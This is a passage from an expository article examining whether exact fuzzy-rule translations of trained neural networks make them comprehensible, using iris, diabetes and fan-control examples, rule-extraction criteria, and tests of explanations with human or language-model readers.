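The remaining premise is that understanding one system removes the mystery from any other system that computes the same function. For example, a programmer might write source code that calculates the tax on a purchase, which a compiler then turns into machine instructions. Someone who has read the source can predict the compiled program's output and explain why a bill came to a particular amount, so understanding does carry over for those purposes. The source is much less help in working out what one machine instruction does, or what would happen if a fault changed it.

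The 1997 rules have an advantage over the source code here, because each rule's firing strength is the output of a particular hidden unit. A reader who understood the rules would know something about the network's parts as well as its outputs. But the network never computes the degree to which each separate condition in a rule holds, because a hidden unit applies the logistic function only once, to the finished sum.

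Benítez and colleagues were also translating in the opposite direction from a compiler, so a closer comparison is a decompiler, a program that turns machine instructions back into source code. Compilers usually discard variable names and all the programmer's comments, so decompiled code is full of invented names such as v1 and v2. Even when the code is correct and in a language that programmers read every day, an expert can need days to work out what it is for. People can understand source code in general without understanding a particular piece of it, and the same is true of fuzzy rules.

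The fourth premise also works in reverse. If understanding the rules means understanding the network, then people who don't understand the network don't yet understand the rules. Benítez and colleagues started from the complaint that nobody had satisfactorily explained how neural networks behave. The theorem alone can't show whether the network is easier to understand than people thought or the rules are harder to understand than they look. That takes evidence from people who have tried to read the rules.

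### Precision and significance

Long before the equivalence proofs, Zadeh gave a reason to expect trouble. His principle of incompatibility holds that as a system becomes more complex, people become less able to describe its behaviour in ways that are both precise and significant, until they reach a threshold beyond which "precision and significance (or relevance) become almost mutually exclusive characteristics".

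Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets as a way to deal with this by giving up precision. The word "red" is much less precise than a wavelength, but it is enough for most purposes. He thought people rely on such labels because they can act on a summary, and he noted that a summary only approximates what it summarises. A fuzzy rule in his sense leaves out most of the detail. An exact translation of a network uses the notation he invented for summaries, but it can't leave out detail in this way because it has to preserve the network's function exactly.

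Mantas and colleagues use the principle to argue that exact methods for neural networks, including those of 1997 and 2002, offer the "same comprehension, but with other words". On the same page, though, they claim that their own rules express the network exactly and "thus" describe it more comprehensibly. If exact methods only change the words, exactness can't be the reason for the improvement. Any gain has to come from the choice of words, in their case the idea of similarity to a weight vector.

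The iris flowers show what a less exact description can look like. One of the exact 1997 rules tests whether a sepal is wider than about 137.5 cm. Duch and colleagues trained a network on the same data set while pushing its weights towards 0, 1 or −1 and making its S-curves steeper until they became steps. The result was three rules:

- If the petal is shorter than 2.55 cm, the flower is *Iris setosa*.
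- If the petal is wider than 1.66 cm, it is *Iris virginica*.
- If the petal is longer than 2.55 cm and narrower than 1.66 cm, it is *Iris versicolor*.

These rules ignore the sepals and misclassify 3 of the 150 flowers, and a gardener could apply them with a ruler. The comparison illustrates the trade-off Zadeh described, but it isn't a controlled one. Duch and colleagues changed the network during training, so their rules do not explain the network that Benítez and colleagues had.

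Zadeh stated the principle informally and had in mind mainly systems that involve people, such as economies. It is also about complex systems, and a network with two or three hidden units may be simple enough to describe both exactly and clearly. The principle gives a reason to doubt that exact translations will stay readable as networks grow, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

### What a restatement can add

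A defender of the 1997 conclusion can reply that a translation can be useful without adding information. MCMXCVII and 1997 are the same number, but most people find the second easier to subtract from, and restating the symptom unit as "at least 3 of 5" helps in the same way. This is a good reply, so the complaint that "the rules only contain the weights again" is not enough on its own to dismiss them. But these translations help because they move something into a form the reader already handles well, and the i-or rules move the symptom unit out of such a form.

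The defender can also point out that a person can read the direction of each condition, the thresholds and the defaults from the rules without calculating anything.

The directions can guarantee how an input affects the output. In a network with one output, if an input's weight and the unit's output weight have the same sign in every hidden unit, raising that input never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. If the two signs are opposite in every unit, raising the input never raises the output. Such guarantees become rare as networks grow. If the signs were random, one would hold for half the inputs in a network with two hidden units, but for only one input in 512 in a network with ten. Training doesn't choose signs at random, so these figures only indicate how quickly the guarantees could disappear.

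The thresholds are less informative. For the unit with weights 2 and −1, the weighted sum becomes positive when x_1 exceeds half of x_2, so no single threshold for x_1, including the 1.1 in its rule, is right for every x_2.

The defaults are the strongest part of the reply. The default in the diabetes network of Mantas and colleagues is "no diabetes", and with only two hidden units it is possible to check what that means. If a and b are the outputs of the two units, the answer is "diabetes" when

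1.975a − 1.9b − 0.5 ≥ 0.

If the two units are equally active, the left side is between −0.5 and −0.425, so the answer is always "no diabetes". The answer changes only when a exceeds b by at least 0.22 to 0.25, depending on how active the second unit is. So the network outputs "diabetes" when the first unit is ahead of the second by at least about a quarter of its range. This describes everything that happens after the hidden layer correctly and readably.

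Someone could have worked this out from the three numbers in the formula without any fuzzy rules. But the word "default" prompts the reader to ask what the network answers when the evidence is balanced, a useful question that might never occur to someone looking at a column of weights. The account is also short because the network has only two hidden units, and it does not explain what makes a or b large.

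### Duch's account of the degrees

The most substantial reply, from Duch, gives the degrees a meaning that doesn't depend on linguistic labels. He reads a logistic unit's output as roughly the probability that a crisp condition is true of imprecisely measured inputs. Duch developed this idea in a preprint dated 2004, which appeared in a journal in 2005, but its core was already in his 2000 paper with Adamczak, Grąbczewski and Jankowski.

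Suppose an instrument can be off by up to 1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, and the crisp condition is "the true value is greater than 0". If the instrument reads 0.5, the true value lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Three quarters of that interval is above 0, so the condition is true with probability 0.75. The probability is 0 for readings up to −1, rises in a straight line as (x + 1)/2 for readings x between −1 and 1, and stays at 1 for higher readings.

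Measurement errors are more often bell-shaped. If they follow a Gaussian curve with standard deviation s, the condition "the true value is greater than a" has a probability that rises smoothly with the reading x and is close to

σ(1.7 · (x − a)/s).

The smaller the error, the steeper the curve, and with no error it becomes a step. The 2000 paper gives the slope as 2.4/(√2 · s), or about 1.7/s. The 2004 preprint gives it as 1.7 times s and swaps x and a, apparently a misprint. As printed, the probability would fall as the reading rose.

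The logistic function is also exact if the errors follow its derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). This is a bell-shaped curve with an area of 1, similar to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The area of the part above the threshold is then σ(x − a).

A hidden unit applies the function to a weighted sum, so the errors in the inputs combine. If every input has an independent Gaussian error of size s, the error in the sum is s times the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The standard logistic function corresponds to an error of about 1.7 in the sum, so the implied error in each input is about 1.7 divided by that length. A unit with large weights therefore behaves as if its inputs were accurate. Duch also shows that when several inputs have errors of other shapes, such as the flat one above, their combined error is usually close to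 bell-shaped, so an S-curve is a natural choice even if no single instrument has Gaussian errors.

This interpretation also makes sense of the whole network's output. In the earlier example, 80·σ(2x_1 − x_2) − 30·σ(x_2), we can replace the two S-curves with crisp conditions, adding 80 if x_1 is more than half of x_2 and subtracting 30 if x_2 is greater than 0. At a reading of (1.5, 0.5), the first condition is true with probability 0.924 and the second with probability 0.622. The average result over the possible true values is 0.924 × 80 − 0.622 × 30 = 55.3, which is the network's output.

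However, a measurement has only one error, while each hidden unit implies its own. In the example, the second unit implies an error of 1.7 in x_2. The first unit implies an error of 1.7 in 2x_1 − x_2, which the error in x_2 already fully accounts for, so x_1 would have to be perfectly accurate. Adding a third unit that computes σ(x_1) would require x_1 to have an error of 1.7, and no set of independent errors fits all three units. The probabilities in an ordinary trained network are therefore hypothetical, describing what the output would mean if the measurements had errors of the right size.

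Duch's own application avoids this problem by starting from crisp rules. He and his colleagues derived rules for psychiatric diagnosis from about 1,600 women's cases and as many men's, each described by 14 scales from a personality questionnaire. They then assumed a Gaussian error in every scale, set as a percentage of the scale's range, and chose the percentage that worked best. For one set of rules, an error of 1.1% to 1.5% raised agreement with the original diagnoses from 95% to 97.5%. For one patient, with an assumed error of 3%, a rule with five conditions held to degree 0.38. Two of the patient's scores were near the edges of the ranges the rule required, with a 56.4% and a 66.7% chance of really being inside them. These chances multiply to 0.38, so a psychologist can trace the degree back to the two doubtful scores.

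Even here, the error size was simply chosen to give the best results, and Duch writes that the true uncertainty of the scales is unknown. But the degree has a clear meaning, because the rules existed first and each condition concerns one scale that psychologists already use. An ordinary network's hidden units mix all their inputs, and Duch concedes that such combinations may make no sense as variables. He recommends pruning the network or allowing it to mix only inputs of the same type. Either change produces a different network, so this route to understanding loses the exact equivalence on which the 1997 argument rests.

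## Whether people could read the extracted rules

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks before the 1997 theorem, and they had standard ways to judge the result. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might not reach their full potential without some form of explanation, and set out criteria that later papers kept using. *Understanding the data*, a set of notes by Duch, groups them under three headings: the type of rule a method can produce, the quality of the rules, and whether the method analyses individual units or treats the network as a whole. Quality has four parts:

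- Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the network agree.
- Consistency means that rules extracted after separate training runs classify new cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules.

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. The breast cancer network of 2002 classified 450 of its 457 training cases correctly. Rules that got all 457 right would agree with the network on 450 of them, a fidelity of 98.5%, while perfectly faithful rules would repeat its seven mistakes. Which set of rules is better depends on whether the reader wants to learn about cancer or about the network.

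### Counting rules and conditions

An exact translation has perfect fidelity by construction, so fidelity can't show which of several exact translations is best. In 2006, Mantas and colleagues compared three methods on three of the standard criteria, expressive power, fidelity and comprehensibility. The methods produced similar types of rule and all matched their networks, so they differed only in comprehensibility. Mantas and colleagues judged this only by the counts of rules and conditions given earlier, which favored their own two-rule method.

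They left out consistency, which would have been a harder test. If an engineer retrains the diabetes network from different random weights, the new network may classify nearly every patient as the old one did but have a quite different "prototype of a diabetic patient". That difference would matter a good deal to a doctor who had learned something from the first prototype, but the usual measure of consistency would miss it because it compares classifications, not the content of the rules.

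Researchers outside fuzzy logic also count rules. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts networks exactly into decision trees, layer by layer, according to which hidden units are active. Its three indicators are fidelity, the number of rules and conditions, and the transparency of the interpretation. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik approximated the network instead. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree that imitates the network's outputs on a set of inputs. They judged the trees by fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility.

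The number of rules is worth measuring, since nobody can follow a thousand of them. But a low count doesn't show that a translation is useful, since any two-class network can be fitted by two one-condition rules that explain nothing. Kuncheva describes fuzzy systems as "presumably understandable to the end-user of the system", and the evidence available in 2000 supported nothing stronger than "presumably". Her limit of three to five labels per variable is sensible, but she states it without a test.

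### Making a trained radial-basis network readable

Radial-basis networks should be the easiest case, because their Gaussian curves suit phrases such as "about 30". Yet training usually damages the readability of their rules, and not only by giving "hot" two definitions, as in the 1998 example. There are three common faults:

- There are too many sets, because every unit brings its own set for every input.
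- The sets overlap so much that no words distinguish them. One centred at 25°C and another at 25.5°C would both be "about 25".
- Rules with nearly the same condition can have very different conclusions, like the earlier pair of 200 and −80 that averaged to the right fan speed.

An engineer can repair such a network by merging similar sets and then adjusting the conclusions to compensate. The fan network from the section on radial-basis units, whose numbers are invented, illustrates the steps and the drawback. Its four trained units contain eight fuzzy sets, two for each of the words "hot", "mild", "humid" and "dry".

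The engineer begins by measuring how similar the sets are. A common measure divides the area two curves share by the area they cover together, so identical sets score 1 and sets that barely touch score near 0. The two "mild" sets score 0.64 and the two "hot" sets only 0.45. The "hot" set in the rule for dry air is more similar to the "mild" set in the rule for humid air, at 0.58, than to the other "hot" set. A program that merged every pair above 0.55 would therefore put three of the four temperature sets into one group, and the hot, dry rule would have the same temperature set as both mild rules. The engineer can merge by the original labels instead in this example, but a network trained from random values has no such labels.

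Next, the engineer replaces each pair with one set that has the average centre and the average width:

| Label | Trained sets (centre, width) | Shared set |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 33°C, 8 and 26°C, 12 | 29.5°C, 10 |
| Mild | 21°C, 9 and 17°C, 11 | 19°C, 10 |
| Humid | 74%, 8 and 66%, 9 | 70%, 8.5 |
| Dry | 37%, 12 and 45%, 11 | 41%, 11.5 |

The rules now share one definition of each word, but they no longer compute the network's function. At nine readings (18, 25 and 32°C, each at 40, 55 and 70% humidity), the network's speeds range from 32 to 82. The merged rules have a root-mean-square error of 7.5 and a maximum error of 13.7.

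The last step keeps the four shared sets fixed and uses least squares to fit the four speeds to the network's outputs at those readings. The speed changes from 90 to 87 for hot and humid air, from 60 to 51 for hot and dry air, from 50 to 38 for mild and humid air, and from 20 to 29 for mild and dry air. The average error falls to 5.1 and the largest to 7.9.

No choice of speeds removes the rest of the mismatch. At all three temperatures, the trained network runs the fan more slowly at 55% humidity than at 40%, and then much faster at 70%. Between the centres of "dry" and "humid", rules with shared sets can only move steadily from one speed to the other, so they can't reproduce the dip. An operator probably wouldn't want the dip, since a fan has no obvious reason to slow down as the air gets damper. The rules with shared sets may control the fan better, but they describe the network less accurately,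 and anyone who used them to look for its faults would miss the dip.

A gentler repair is to keep training the network with an added penalty that grows as sets with the same label move apart. The sets converge gradually, which gives the other parameters time to adapt. The retrained network has shared sets, so the rules again match it exactly, but the original network still lacks a readable translation.

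### Iris rules, long and short

Several groups extracted rules from networks trained on measurements of iris flowers, which allows a comparison on real data. Kasabov (1996), in *Learning fuzzy rules and approximate reasoning in fuzzy neural networks*, gave each of the four measurements three labels (small, medium and large) and trained a network on the degrees to which 120 flowers fitted the labels. The network had 12 inputs, six hidden units and nine outputs, and it classified all 30 remaining flowers correctly.

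Kasabov's extraction method is approximate. It discards connections with weights below a threshold, which left nine rules whose conditions still had weights, such as "petal length is large (8.8)". It then removes the weights and also makes a separate rule from any condition strong enough to trigger its rule alone. This produced 14 rules with 28 conditions. With a standard fuzzy inference method, these rules classified 27 of the 30 test flowers correctly, misclassified one *virginica* and left two tied between species.

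To recover the lost accuracy, Kasabov used five labels instead of three. The new rule set classified all 30 test flowers correctly but contained 104 rules. According to Kasabov, finer labels have to make up for the information lost with the weights. With only 30 flowers, an increase from 27 to 30 correct is weak evidence of a real improvement.

The extra rules in the set of 104 add little. Seventy of the 104 concern *versicolor*. One gives *versicolor* a very low score if the petal length is very small, and another does the same if it is large. Forty-one of the remaining rules contain one of these two conditions, add conditions on the other three measurements, and reach the same conclusion. Several rules appear twice. Another one-condition rule gives *virginica* a very high score if the sepal width is small. Read alone, this rule is misleading about irises, since *versicolor* has the narrowest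 sepals on average. It also reveals little about how the network classifies flowers, because other rules, mostly about petals, outweigh it.

Duch's group aimed for short rules from the start. In *Understanding the data*, Duch describes one version step by step:

1. Histograms of the data divide each measurement into small, medium and large, which turns four measurements into 12 yes-or-no inputs. This loses some information: three *versicolor* flowers become identical to *virginica* flowers, so no rules on these inputs can exceed 98% accuracy.
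2. A network with one output for each species and no hidden units learns from these inputs, while a penalty pushes every weight towards 0, 1 or −1. After 1,000 passes through the data, all the weights are within 0.05 of one of those values.
3. The researcher reads the rules from the weights that remain. For *versicolor*, only medium petal length and medium petal width have non-zero weights, and the unit needs both. Nothing connects the sepals to any output.
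4. The researcher adjusts the boundaries between small, medium and large, retrains, and repeats. Two or three rounds are usually enough.

With a weaker penalty, the network keeps more connections and makes fewer mistakes, so the researcher can choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter set of rules. The table gives the sizes and accuracies Duch lists, with a final "otherwise" counted as a rule and a condition. NEFCLASS, a neuro-fuzzy system by Nauck, Nauck and Kruse, learns fuzzy rules directly.

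| Rules | Type | Rules | Conditions | Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duch's group, petal width only | Crisp | 3 | 3 | 1 | 96.0% |
| Duch's group, both petal measurements | Crisp | 3 | 4 | 2 | 98.0% |
| Duch's group, weaker penalty | Crisp | 4 | 11 | 3 | 98.7% |
| NEFCLASS | Fuzzy | 7 | 28 | 4 | 96.7% |
| NEFCLASS, after selecting measurements | Fuzzy | 4 | 6 | 2 | 96.7% |
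| Kasabov, three labels | Fuzzy | 14 | 28 | 4 | 95.7% |
| Kasabov, five labels | Fuzzy | 104 | 368 | 4 | 95.0% |

The rule sets differ in size by a factor of a hundred, but their accuracies hardly distinguish the methods, since one flower changes the accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and most of the figures come from flowers that the method had already used. Another crisp set of the same size, by Weiss and Kapouleas, scores 97.3% on all the flowers and 96% when each flower in turn is left out and then tested.

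An exact translation of the 1997 kind has four conditions in each rule, including one on sepal width that no iris can violate. A network with only two hidden units and three outputs would give six such rules, with 24 conditions in total. These rules would be exactly as accurate as the network, but the reader would have to combine their conditions with i-or. The petal-width rules use one measurement and two cut-off points, 0.95 cm and 1.65 cm, and misclassify six of the 150 flowers.

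Crisp rules can also leave uncertain cases unclassified, so a user knows which ones to check another way. Duch tightened the boundaries of the two-measurement rules and obtained a set that makes no mistakes on 139 flowers and gives no answer for the other 11, eight *virginica* and three *versicolor*.

Straight cuts separate the iris species well, so Duch is right that for irises "nothing is gained by fuzzification", but fuzzy rules do help on some other problems. In Kuncheva's example, one class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around (4, 2) and the other is spread evenly over a square. The best possible boundary between them is a circle of radius 2.15 around (4, 2). Two fuzzy rules reproduce it exactly: "if x_1 is about 4 and x_2 is about 2, then the first class", and a rule for the second class that always fires. Crisp thresholds on single inputs could only approximate the circle with a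 staircase of small steps. So fuzzy rules can be short, readable and exact, at least when a designer knows the right shape beforehand. Even here, the wording gives the circle's centre but not its radius, which depends on the numbers that define "about".

### Tests with readers

The strongest evidence that people understood the rules would be that they could use them to predict the network's output for new cases, name the change in a patient's measurements that would reverse a diagnosis, or find a fault that the experimenter had planted, for example by swapping two columns of the data before training. A fair experiment would give a second group the bare weights and a third group only a few examples of the network's answers. If the group with the rules did no better than the other two, the rules would have added nothing they could use.

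None of the exact translations described earlier seems to have been tested in an experiment like this. Instead, the researchers read the rules themselves. Mantas and colleagues reported that their extracted rules were "coherent with the standard knowledge" about each problem. This agreement is weak support, because people who already know that glucose matters in diabetes will recognise it in almost any list that mentions it. Surprising statements are more informative, and if the one about high insulin in healthy patients is a fault, the researchers missed it in the one recorded reading of these rules.

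The gap extends beyond fuzzy rules. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (2021) reports that researchers had developed methods that produce if-then rules because such rules should be more intuitive for people, but had made little effort to assess objectively how explainable the rules are. Volunteers have been tested on decision tables, decision trees and lists of crisp rules, but those experiments can't settle whether people could read the 1997 rules. The volunteers combined conditions with the ordinary "and" and "or", while the 1997 rules use i-or, which is the part people would have to learn.

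Even without volunteers, it is possible to work out how well a literal reader would do. The hidden unit with weights 2 and −1 has a rule that begins "x_1 is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or x_2 is not greater than approximately 2.2". In this example, both inputs are equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 4, and the reader treats each condition as simply true or false to judge whether the unit's output is above 0.5.

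The output is always above 0.5 when both conditions are true and always below when both are false, so a literal reader is never wrong in these cases, which make up only 42% of the inputs. In the other 58%, one condition is true and the other false, and the rule gives the reader no way to decide between them. The reader would need the two degrees and the formula for i-or, and multiplying by the weights would be quicker. The same reader would be right every time with the sentence "x_1 is more than half of x_2".

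This calculation covers one small unit, and real readers do not apply rules so literally. With practice, a person might learn to judge which condition is further from its threshold and get many of the remaining cases right, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### How researchers test explanations now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers who study the internals of large language models commonly test a description of a unit in two ways. The first tests whether the description predicts the unit's activity. Someone, often another language model, writes a short description of what activates the unit, such as "dates in legal documents". A second reader, who sees only the description, predicts how active the unit will be on new texts, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real activity. The new texts have to include some that don't activate the unit, or a description that is much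 too broad would score well. In the second test, the researchers set the unit to zero or force it to a high value, and observe whether the model's output changes as the description implies. If the model handles dates in contracts just as well without the unit, the description may fit what activates the unit but not what the unit contributes.

No fuzzy translation of an ordinary trained network appears to have met either test with people or language models as the readers. A computer that applied the 1997 rules would pass both, because each rule's firing strength is the hidden unit's output, and deleting the unit has the same effect as deleting its rule. In the earlier network with two outputs, deleting the second hidden unit raises y_1 from 55.3 to 73.9, and so does deleting its rule. With the all-permutations rule base, the engineer would have to rewrite every rule, because every rule mentions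 every unit. But a computer's success only restates the theorem that the rules and the network compute the same function. The present-day tests are demanding because the predictor has to work from the words, and for more than half of the inputs to a unit with two weights, a literal reader of the 1997 words could not give an answer.
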